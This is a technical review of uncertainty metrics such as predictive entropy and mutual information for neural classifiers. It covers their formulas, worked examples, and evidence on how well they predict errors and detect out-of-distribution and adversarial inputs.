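# Predictive Entropy and Other Uncertainty Metrics as Proxies for Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Detection

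## What the uncertainty metrics measure and what they are asked to predict

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "healthy" or "diseased" for a retinal scan. Classifiers today are usually neural networks, which end with a step called the softmax that turns raw scores into a probability for each class. These probabilities are positive and add up to one. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that uses such probabilities to estimate how far to trust a prediction. It usually produces one number per input, called an uncertainty metric, and the best known of these metrics is predictive entropy. An engineer sets a threshold, and the system sends any input that scores above it to a human expert or gives no answer.

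Researchers use these metrics to catch ordinary mistakes and to flag two kinds of input. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a network that has only learned handwritten digits. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Some researchers also treat the metrics as evidence of a model's robustness, meaning how often it still classifies correctly under attack. In every case the metric is a proxy. Researchers don't directly observe whether an input is unfamiliar or doctored, so they compute a number from the model's probabilities and hope that it tracks the property they care about.

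The theory behind the metrics distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compares it to measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings differ a little each time and taking more of them does not improve the ruler. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data could reduce. A network trained on pictures of one cat and 100 dogs will do badly on cats, and more cat pictures would help. The case for using uncertainty to detect OOD inputs rests mostly on epistemic uncertainty, which should be high for inputs unlike the training data.

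### Where the several predictions come from

A single network gives one set of probabilities per input, which cannot show whether an equally good network would have predicted differently. Most of the metrics therefore need several predictions for the same input. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the methods that produce them.

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Training updates a prior distribution on the data using Bayes' rule, and each sample from the resulting posterior is a complete network with its own prediction. Practitioners can compute the posterior exactly only for the simplest networks, so they approximate it with either Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that stays close to the true posterior, or variational inference, which fits a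 simpler distribution in its place.

MC dropout takes much less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network at each step. MC dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats the varying outputs as draws from a BNN. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starts, without using Bayesian inference.

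These methods differ in how varied their predictions are. The members of a deep ensemble tend to settle into different solutions, while MC dropout and variational BNNs stay near a single one. Gillis and Trappenberg report that MC dropout and variational BNNs therefore tend to understate epistemic uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) found in its tests that the quality of each method's approximation affected the scores at least as strongly as the choice of metric. Any result about mutual information therefore depends on the method used to estimate it.

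### The formulas

Suppose M models classify the same input into one of C classes. The models may be draws from a BNN, forward passes with dropout, or members of an ensemble. Let p_m(c) be the probability that model m gives to class c, and let p̄(c) be its average over the models. The Shannon entropy of a set of probabilities is H[p] = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c), measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log C, when all classes are equally likely.

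| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, turned into an uncertainty | 1 − max_c p̄(c) |
| Predictive entropy | H[p̄] = −Σ_c p̄(c) log p̄(c) |
| Expected entropy | (1/M) Σ_m H[p_m] |
| Mutual information | H[p̄] − (1/M) Σ_m H[p_m] |
| Class variance | (1/C) Σ_c (1/M) Σ_m (p_m(c) − p̄(c))² |
| Pairwise KL | the average of KL(p_m ‖ p_n) over all ordered pairs of different models, where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)) |

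Maximum softmax probability and predictive entropy also work with a single network, but mutual information, class variance and pairwise KL need more than one because they measure disagreement between networks. With M = 1, predictive entropy equals expected entropy, so mutual information is zero for every input.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain mutual information as the amount we would expect to learn about the model's parameters from the true label. We would learn nothing if all the plausible models gave the same probabilities, because the label would be equally likely under each of them. If half the models were sure of one class and half of the other, the label would be strong evidence against half of them.

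### Four models and two classes

A small calculation shows how much the metrics can differ. Four models judge whether an input belongs to class A or class B, and the left-hand column gives the probability each assigns to A. All entropies are in nats.

| Probability of A in the four models | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Class variance | Pairwise KL | 1 − maximum probability |
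|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 | 3.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.040 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

When the four models' average probability is 0.5, predictive entropy is 0.693, the maximum for two classes. This is true whether all four models output 0.5 or two output values near 0 and two output values near 1. Ideally, the models would all output 0.5 for a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and would split between confident predictions for an input unlike anything in the training data. The main argument for using mutual information is that it can distinguish these two cases, while predictive entropy cannot.

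Mutual information also has a weakness. When the models assign a class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, they still disagree about which class is more likely, but mutual information falls from 0.637 to 0.082 because each model's prediction is uncertain and the formula counts most of the entropy as aleatoric. Gillis and Trappenberg list this among the metric's known failures.

The case where all four models give the same class a probability of 0.99 matters most for safety. Predictive entropy is 0.056 and mutual information is zero, and neither value changes if the true class is B and all four models are wrong, because none of the formulas uses the true label. The metrics measure how uncertain the models' predictions are and how much they disagree, so they cannot detect an error that every model makes with confidence. How common such errors are, especially far from the training data, depends on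 the networks and cannot be determined from the formulas.

### How the metrics constrain one another

Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, because it equals predictive entropy minus expected entropy. Expected entropy is an average of entropies, so it cannot be negative. Mutual information equals predictive entropy only when each model puts all its probability on a single class.

Smith and Gal pointed out that an attacker who raises the probability of a wrong class makes the averaged prediction more lopsided, which lowers predictive entropy. This also lowers the maximum possible mutual information. If predictive entropy is 0.056, for example, mutual information is at most 0.056. But an attacked input can still rank above ordinary ones under this bound. If ordinary inputs have a mutual information of 0.001, an attacked input at 0.05 still stands out.

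The same paper explains why class variance, a rather ad hoc metric that earlier researchers had used with some success, behaves much like mutual information. Written out in full,

mutual information = Σ_c [ (1/M) Σ_m p_m(c) log p_m(c) − p̄(c) log p̄(c) ].

Now replace each log p by p − 1, the first term of its Taylor series around 1. The linear terms cancel, because the average of p_m(c) is p̄(c) by definition, and what remains is

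mutual information ≈ Σ_c [ (1/M) Σ_m p_m(c)² − p̄(c)² ] = C × class variance.

Class variance is thus the leading term of mutual information, up to a constant. In the example, when the models' probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the approximation gives 0.080 and the true value is 0.082. When the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it gives 0.480 and the true value is 0.637. The approximation gets worse as the models disagree more, and large disagreement is the case of interest.

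Its accuracy at mild disagreement is also partly due to the example, in which both classes average 0.5. Toure and Stephens expand the entropy function itself and get a different leading term, which is half the sum, over classes, of the variance divided by the average probability. The two formulas coincide when the averages are 0.5 but differ for rare classes. If two models give a class probabilities of 0.001 and 0.019, the variance is 0.000081, the same as for 0.491 and 0.509, although in the rare case one probability is nineteen times the other. Dividing by the average gives the rare class fifty times the weight. That matters when the rare class is a dangerous disease, but the division also makes the approximation less reliable as the average probability approaches zero.

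Pairwise KL is the metric most sensitive to disagreement, and it has no upper limit. If the two camps' probabilities in the example move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.999 and 0.001, mutual information rises only from 0.637 to 0.685, just under its maximum, while pairwise KL rises from 3.00 to about 4.6. Gillis and Trappenberg see this sensitivity and the metric's fragility as the same property, because one model that gives a class a probability near zero can dominate the average.

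### One quantity under several names

Papers use different names for the same uncertainty metrics, so anyone comparing them has to check the formulas. Predictive entropy is the worst case. Smith and Gal say that it mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so it is commonly called total uncertainty, with expected entropy as the aleatoric part and mutual information as the epistemic part. But Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022), in *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, call the same quantity "epistemic entropy". That label is misleading because predictive entropy is at its maximum when every model assigns 0.5 to each of two classes, even though the models agree completely and mutual information is zero.

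*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) treats aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of whichever model makes the prediction. If that model is the ensemble average, predictive entropy counts as aleatoric. The same formula has therefore been called total, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in the literature.

Papers also classify class variance differently. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) classify it as a measure of total uncertainty, while Smith and Gal treat it as a proxy for mutual information. The arithmetic supports Smith and Gal, because class variance is zero when all four models predict 0.5, whereas a measure of total uncertainty should not be. Pairwise KL also has two versions. Gillis and Trappenberg include each model's comparison with itself, which is always zero, in the average, and would report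 2.25 where Penrod and colleagues' formula gives 3.00. For a fixed number of models, both versions rank inputs the same way, but their raw values are not comparable.

The standard names also rest on assumptions. The split into aleatoric and epistemic parts assumes that the model family can represent the process that generated the data, as *Position* (2026) points out, and Gillis and Trappenberg call it "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data". Mutual information is also an imperfect measure of ignorance because it does not peak when ignorance is complete, one of the objections that *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats from earlier work. With two classes, complete ignorance might mean that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Mutual information is then about 0.19, far below the 0.637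 of the two confident camps.

### Four uses of one score

The least ambitious use of uncertainty metrics is to predict ordinary errors, meaning mistakes on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The usual test is selective prediction, in which the model refuses to answer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong. If it refuses the 20 most uncertain inputs and they include 8 of the errors, it makes 2 mistakes on the remaining 80, and its error rate drops from 10% to 2.5%. Refusing 20 inputs at random would leave the rate at about 10%.

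In theory, the best metric for this purpose depends on the loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that the model should answer inputs in order of expected loss, lowest first, and that the expected loss is a form of total uncertainty. It equals 1 minus the maximum averaged probability if the loss counts errors, and predictive entropy if the loss is logarithmic. These two scores rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but can rank them differently when there are three. For example, averaged probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a 50% risk of error and an entropy of 0.693, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give a lower risk, 40%, but a higher entropy, 0.950. All this assumes that the averaged probabilities are accurate, which is a strong assumption.

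The choice of metric seems to matter little on familiar data. Schweighofer and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten-member ensembles on four image datasets and measured accuracy as the classifier rejected between none and half of the inputs. The summary score was 90.2 for predictive entropy, 90.1 for both expected entropy and mutual information, and 89.8 for pairwise KL, against a baseline of 83.0. The same researchers then tested OOD inputs by giving networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, pictures from an unrelated dataset of scenes. The high correlations between the metrics mostly vanished.

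OOD detection is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two OOD inputs score 0.6 and 0.3, and two ordinary inputs score 0.5 and 0.1, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

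Now suppose the ordinary input that scored 0.1 had been ambiguous and scored 0.65. The OOD scores are unchanged, but the AUROC falls to 0.25. A metric that responds to ambiguity can predict ordinary errors very well, because errors happen on ambiguous inputs, but that same response can make it poor at OOD detection.

AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the target inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector that catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones raises about 55 false alarms for each OOD input it catches.

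Adversarial detection uses the same measure, but an attacker has chosen the input to make the model confidently wrong, so uncertainty can be lower on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. In one test by Smith and Gal on pictures of cats and dogs, this happened almost every time with predictive entropy from MC dropout, which had an AUROC of 0.07. Mutual information, computed from the same dropout passes, reached 0.73. Nobody has optimised OOD inputs to make the model confident, so good OOD detection is weak evidence that a score will detect attacks. Success against attacks is no better as evidence about OOD detection, because a detector may pick up a peculiarity of one attack that a photograph of an unfamiliar object lacks.

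Robustness is a property of a model, usually its accuracy on attacked inputs, while the other three uses each rank inputs for a given model. A model that misclassifies every attacked input but gives each one a higher uncertainty than any ordinary input is a perfect detector with no robustness. If a model instead classifies every attacked input correctly and with confidence, it is fully robust, but its uncertainty is useless for detecting the attack. High average uncertainty is not a sign of a good model either, since a model that outputs a probability of 0.5 for every input has the highest possible entropy and has learned nothing. Penrod and colleagues therefore tested robustness, adversarial detection and OOD detection separately, and no model was best at all three.

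### The data manifold

Much of the reasoning about attacked and unfamiliar inputs is geometric. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Almost every point in that space looks like static. The images that look like handwritten digits occupy a thin part of it, because digits vary in comparatively few ways, such as slant, thickness and loop size. The data manifold is the surface on or near which the data lie. Its number of dimensions is the intrinsic dimension, and the codimension is the number of input dimensions minus the intrinsic dimension.

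Penrod and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy datasets. In one, clusters of points lie along a straight line in a plane. The line has one dimension and the plane has two, so the codimension is one. A small step along the line is on-manifold and reaches another plausible data point, while a step away from the line is off-manifold and reaches a region without data. The other dataset is the half moons, two interlocking crescents whose points spread in both directions of the plane. Its intrinsic dimension is two and its codimension is zero, so no direction leads off the manifold, although a point can still be far from the crescents.

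Fading a 1 into a 7 pixel by pixel usually produces an image off the manifold, because it looks like two overlaid digits, which no one would write. A carelessly written digit that could be either one stays on the manifold. Smith and Gal build on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, where the training data do little to constrain the model. If so, mutual information should rise on adversarial examples, because models that agree near the data may disagree farther from it. Predictive entropy should rise on them too, but it should also rise on the careless digit, which is a false alarm. How much the models can disagree depends on the codimension, and Penrod and colleagues found that the usefulness of each metric changed with it.

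## Theory: what the metrics do far from the training data

A single network of the most common kind provably becomes more certain when an input moves far enough from its training data. The case for detecting OOD inputs by their uncertainty assumes that the network becomes less certain.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such a network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

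The proof starts by noting that, for any input x, each hidden unit is either on and passes its sum along unchanged, or off and outputs zero. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network is a sequence of affine maps, each of which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Such a sequence is itself an affine map, so the raw scores that enter the softmax are Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Every region is an intersection of half-spaces and is therefore convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

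Multiplying an input x by a growing factor t moves the point tx along a straight ray. Once the ray leaves a region, it cannot return, because the regions are convex and the stretch in between would have to lie inside the region too. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the raw score of class k is t(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. The class with the largest v_k · x outscores every other class by a margin that grows linearly with t. The softmax exponentiates these margins, so that class's probability tends to one. The proof requires the rows of V to differ from one another, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network.

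A network with one input, x, and two hidden units is enough to show this. The first unit outputs max(0, x) and the second outputs max(0, x − 1). The raw score for class A is the first unit's output, and the raw score for class B is three times the second unit's output.

| Input x | Units that are on | Score for A | Score for B | Higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | neither | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (tie) |
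| 1 | first | 1 | 0 | 0.731 (A) |
| 2 | both | 2 | 3 | 0.731 (B) |
| 4 | both | 4 | 9 | 0.993 (B) |
| 10 | both | 10 | 27 | 0.99999996 (B) |

If the training data lay between 0 and 2, the network would be far more confident at 10 than anywhere in that range. Negative inputs are the exception. Both units are off there, so both rows of V are zero and therefore identical, and the probability stays at 0.5 however negative the input is.

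Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfident networks, does not prevent high confidence far from the training data. The margins between the scores still grow without limit, so the network reaches the same confidence at a greater distance.

### What happens to the other metrics

Several networks might disagree far from the data even if each one is confident, so Ulmer and Cinà extended the analysis to ensembles and MC dropout. They prove that maximum softmax probability, class variance, predictive entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values as one input feature grows without limit and the others stay fixed.

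This follows from the single-network argument. Each network has its own regions, and the moving input eventually stays in one region of each network. Each network's probabilities then converge, and so do all four metrics, because they are continuous functions of those probabilities.

Ulmer and Cinà prove that the gradient of each metric shrinks to zero, so that small changes to any feature stop affecting the metric. They require that the matrix V of each network's last region contain no zeros, which is meant to exclude movement parallel to a decision boundary, where a small sideways step would still change the prediction. This condition does not fully exclude such movement when the network has one raw score per class. For example, if two classes have scores x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the matrix has no zeros, but raising x₁ leaves the difference between the scores at 2x₂, and the gradient never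 vanishes. A further result in the same paper, that one class ends up with all the probability, adds the missing requirement that the entries for the moving feature differ between classes. The conclusion about fixed values still holds, because all four metrics are constant along the path in this example.

A fixed value need not be low, though. Suppose each of five networks assigns all its probability to one of two classes. Expected entropy is then zero, and predictive entropy and mutual information both equal the entropy of the split between the networks. That entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.500 if they split four to one, and 0.673 if they split three to two. Either metric would therefore flag every distant input in that direction if the networks split three to two, but none if they all agree.

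The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that the models "cannot be used to reliably detect" OOD inputs, but this conclusion also depends on where the scores settle compared with those of ordinary inputs. They suggest that the level at which the scores settle depends on how much the networks disagree, and leave the question open.

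Their illustration uses the half-moons dataset. For a single network, maximum softmax probability was constant over large, unbounded areas away from the data. Mutual information from MC dropout and class variance from an ordinary ensemble also had such areas, although mutual information was lowest around the training data, as it should be. The scores still changed steeply in strips along the decision boundaries, which also extend indefinitely. When several networks have different boundaries, these strips can overlap and cover more or less of the plane. The flat areas were much less apparent for an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. This result fits the split-vote arithmetic, but it comes from only one toy dataset.

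### Images have edges

Some inputs can lie very far from the training data. For example, a spreadsheet can accept a patient's weight entered in grams instead of kilograms, which makes the value a thousand times too large. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images.

Researchers multiplied the pixels of random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers moved the pixels back into that range, at least 98.7% of the images on every dataset still received more than 95% confidence.

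Meaningless inputs that are confidently classified therefore exist inside the box of valid images, but they aren't necessarily typical. On real images from other datasets, the same networks were on average less confident than on their own test images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.850. The digit network's was 0.991 on digits and 0.654 on pictures of clothing, with an AUROC of 0.972. The limit theorem establishes that nothing in the architecture forces confidence down away from the data, but it doesn't determine how often confidence falls anyway at the distances images can reach.

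Inputs far from the training data that receive high confidence are easy to find with a deliberate search. Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images to maximise confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on these images rose to 1.000, and the AUROC fell to 0.035.

### Remedies and their guarantees

A radial basis function (RBF) network avoids the problem by construction. Its score for each class is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γd²), one for each training point, where d is the distance from the input to that point. Far from all the training points every term vanishes, all the scores approach zero, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let A be the largest sum of absolute weight differences between any two classes. Then every probability is within ε of 1/K if the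 distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) log( A / log(1 + Kε) ).

With γ = 1, A = 10, ten classes and ε = 0.01, all the probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 once r exceeds about 2.16. This is the strongest guarantee of the group because it holds at a definite distance. But the distance is between raw inputs, so a digit shifted sideways by a few pixels can be far from the original. Hein and colleagues called proving a comparable result for a class of neural networks "a very important open problem".

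They also tried changing the training instead of the architecture, by penalising confident predictions on noise images and on the nearby images where the network was most confident. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting noise adjusted to maximise confidence rose from 0.035 to 0.999, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, it fell slightly from 0.856 to 0.852. The method carries no guarantee, and the theorem still applies to the retrained network. The median factor by which an input had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 but remained finite.

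Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, kept the architecture and gave the weights a Gaussian distribution. For two classes, the averaged probability is then approximately sigmoid(z), where

z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v),

m is the mean of the raw score, v is its variance, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Far from the data the mean grows in proportion to distance and the variance in proportion to its square. The numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, and z levels off. The confidence therefore has a limit strictly below one. A Gaussian distribution over the last layer alone is enough, which makes the remedy cheap to add to a trained network.

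A Bayesian network can be highly confident far from the training data even if its confidence has a limit below one. Suppose that at distance t the mean score is 2t and the variance is t². The ordinary network's confidence is 0.881 at t = 1 and practically 1 at t = 10. The Bayesian network's confidence is 0.845 at t = 1, 0.959 at t = 10 and 0.961 in the limit, so it is more confident far away than nearby. A wider distribution over the weights lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. The proof covers only two-class problems.

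*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, adds a random function, a Gaussian process, to the raw scores. Its mean is zero and its variance grows with the cube of the distance, so the denominator of z eventually outgrows the numerator. The probabilities then tend to exactly 1/K for any number of classes K. Close to the data, the added variance is negligible and the predictions hardly change. In the example, an extra variance of 0.1t³ lowers the confidence to 0.579 at t = 1,000, but at t = 10 it is 0.904, still higher than at t = 1. A guarantee about the limit may therefore not help with moderately distant inputs, which include most images.

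Distance-aware models try to combine the RBF idea with a deep network. Their output layer becomes less certain as an input's internal features get farther from those of the training data, and their training constrains the earlier layers to keep different inputs apart. Any guarantee about the output layer applies to the inputs only to the extent that the earlier layers preserve distance. Ulmer and Cinà list these models as a promising direction but do not prove any results about them.

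### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the input

All these remedies rely on the premise that low confidence is the right signal for an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject that premise in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, so its uncertainty is about which known label to assign, not whether the input came from the training distribution. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may use features that an aeroplane shares with one of them, and nothing in its training penalises a confident answer for the aeroplane.

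Suppose two hospitals treat the same disease, one seeing only adults and the other only children, and a given set of symptoms implies the same probability of disease at both. A perfect classifier would output the same probabilities for a given child at either hospital, but the child is OOD only at the adult hospital. Any OOD score computed from those probabilities alone would therefore be the same at both hospitals and must be wrong at one of them.

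Real networks are not perfect classifiers, so their confidence may still fall on unfamiliar inputs, as it did in the tests by Hein and colleagues. Li and colleagues looked for unfamiliar inputs that receive high confidence and familiar inputs that receive low confidence, mostly with networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects and could correctly take several labels. The networks were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, even though they belong to the training distribution. The AUROC for separating them from photographs of classes outside ImageNet was only about 0.6.

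The network gave striped textures the same range of uncertainty as ordinary photographs, and every score based on its outputs performed near chance at telling the two apart. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. The same problem appears in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another reached 96.3% accuracy, but at the same kind of threshold it accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

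Sometimes a network loses the information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones before it computes its probabilities. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and a detector based on distances between features reached an AUROC of 0.537. If a dog image and a cat image have the same features, the network gives them the same probabilities, so no metric computed from those probabilities can separate them.

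To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and OOD images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's error (1 minus the AUROC) was over 5% on the hardest dataset. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

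Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that mutual information can also fail to detect OOD inputs, even if it avoids the problem in the hospital example by depending on where the training data lay and not only on p(y|x). As the training set grows without limit, the posterior over the weights concentrates on a single setting. All the sampled models then agree, and mutual information, which measures their disagreement, falls to zero everywhere. OOD inputs still exist in that limit, but a measure of epistemic uncertainty would stop detecting them, even though the model had learned the most.

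In one experiment, a Bayesian last layer was fitted to the fixed features of an ImageNet network, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. More training data made its OOD detection worse, until it was close to the ordinary network's.

The experiment shows that the effect occurs in a last layer, but the thought experiment doesn't fully establish it for whole networks, because more data constrain only the weights that affect predictions on that data. If every training point lies on the line x₂ = 0, adding more such points never constrains the weight on x₂, and the models' predictions can still differ at any point off the line.

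Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs also has limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the third class, but not hamsters and mice. The researchers also trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a set of outliers. Detection improved on most datasets with new classes, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects dropped by more than 10%.

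### The log M bound

*Position* (its full title continues "Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough") reaches a similar conclusion by a mathematical route. Suppose M models are averaged with equal weight, and write max_m p_m(y) for the highest probability that any of them gives to class y. An average cannot exceed its largest term, and it cannot be less than the largest term divided by M, so

(1/M) max_m p_m(y) ≤ p̄(y) ≤ max_m p_m(y).

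Taking the negative logarithm reverses the inequalities. Averaging over the classes, weighted by p̄, then turns the middle term into predictive entropy:

L ≤ H[p̄] ≤ L + log M, where L = −Σ_y p̄(y) log max_m p_m(y).

Predictive entropy is therefore at most L + log M, where L is set by the most confident model for each class. The same inequality limits mutual information to at most log M, because mutual information is the average of KL(p_m ‖ p̄) over the models and p_m(y)/p̄(y) is never more than M. For five models, this limit is 1.609 for any input.

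*Position* infers that such scores saturate, so that different degrees of unfamiliarity get similar values, and that this helps explain why they are poor at OOD detection. The bound implies the saturation but not the poor detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If five models gave every ordinary image a mutual information below 0.4 and every OOD image a value between 0.5 and 1.5, the AUROC would be 1 with every score within the bound. A strictly increasing function can map any score into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking. The bound causes errors only if ordinary inputs reach it too, and mutual information reaches log M only when no two models give any probability to the same class.

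Whether the scores of ordinary and OOD inputs overlap is therefore an empirical question, and *Position* tests it with ensembles of five small networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers tested the ensembles on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers from SVHN, and repeated the experiment with five sets of random starts. The house numbers mostly had high predictive entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 images. Mutual information rose with expected entropy for both kinds of image and was not systematically higher for the house numbers. As the share of house numbers in the test set grew, the average mutual information at a given level of expected entropy fell, the opposite of what the usual interpretation predicts.

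The researchers also removed the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Mutual information gave the worst ordering, while expected entropy and maximum softmax probability did better. The best ordering came from multiplying the model's probability by the true density of the input, which is unavailable to any real system. That result indicates how much a system could gain from knowing which inputs are familiar, but not whether anyone can estimate the density well enough to achieve that gain.

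The networks in this experiment were weak, with an accuracy of about 68% on CIFAR-10. A network that misclassifies a third of ordinary images should be uncertain about many of them, which makes OOD images harder to distinguish by their uncertainty. For comparison, the network that Hein and colleagues trained had an error rate of 8.87% and reached an AUROC of 0.850 on the same two datasets using only maximum softmax probability. *Position* also reports a test with better results for mutual information. When up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training data were swapped, expected entropy rose and accuracy fell, but average mutual information stayed about the same. The metric therefore separated label noise from disagreement on average, even though the two remained correlated from image to image.

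### Modelling the inputs themselves

As a remedy, *Position* proposes estimating p(x), the probability density of the inputs, alongside p(y|x). Several kinds of generative model provide such a density. A normalizing flow, for example, learns an invertible map between images and Gaussian noise, which makes it possible to compute the density at any image. An image with a low density, or likelihood, should be OOD.

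In practice, models often assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10 and found that it almost always gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, for an AUROC of 0.063. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, did no better at 0.064. When they instead trained the flow on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.987. The models fail on images simpler than their training data, even though they never generate such images.

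A better model of the training data would not necessarily improve OOD detection. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD depend on p(x|OOD)/p(x), and a model of the training data gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the training and OOD data are normally distributed with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, respectively. A model with the correct mean of 0 ranks points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model whose mean is very far to the left ranks points by how far to the right they lie, which raises the AUROC to 0.921. Li and colleagues also found that, with ImageNet features, detection steadily improved as they made a density model fit the training data progressively worse.

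Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity that accounts for the upside-down rankings. Let P be the distribution of training images, Q the distribution of OOD images and p_θ the model. The average log-likelihood of training images minus that of OOD images equals

KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

Here H is the entropy of a whole distribution of images, not of class probabilities. A perfect model makes the second term zero, but the difference is still negative if the training images are so much more varied than the OOD images that H(P) − H(Q) exceeds the first term.

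Kim and Yoon tested this by adding faint Gaussian noise to images of house numbers, which raises H(Q). With flows trained on CIFAR-10 or on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photos, the AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. This test adds noise only to OOD images, so it requires knowing which images those are. Their practical method instead compares each test image with stored training images, using features from a separate pretrained network, and adds more noise to less similar images. The flow then scores the noisy image.

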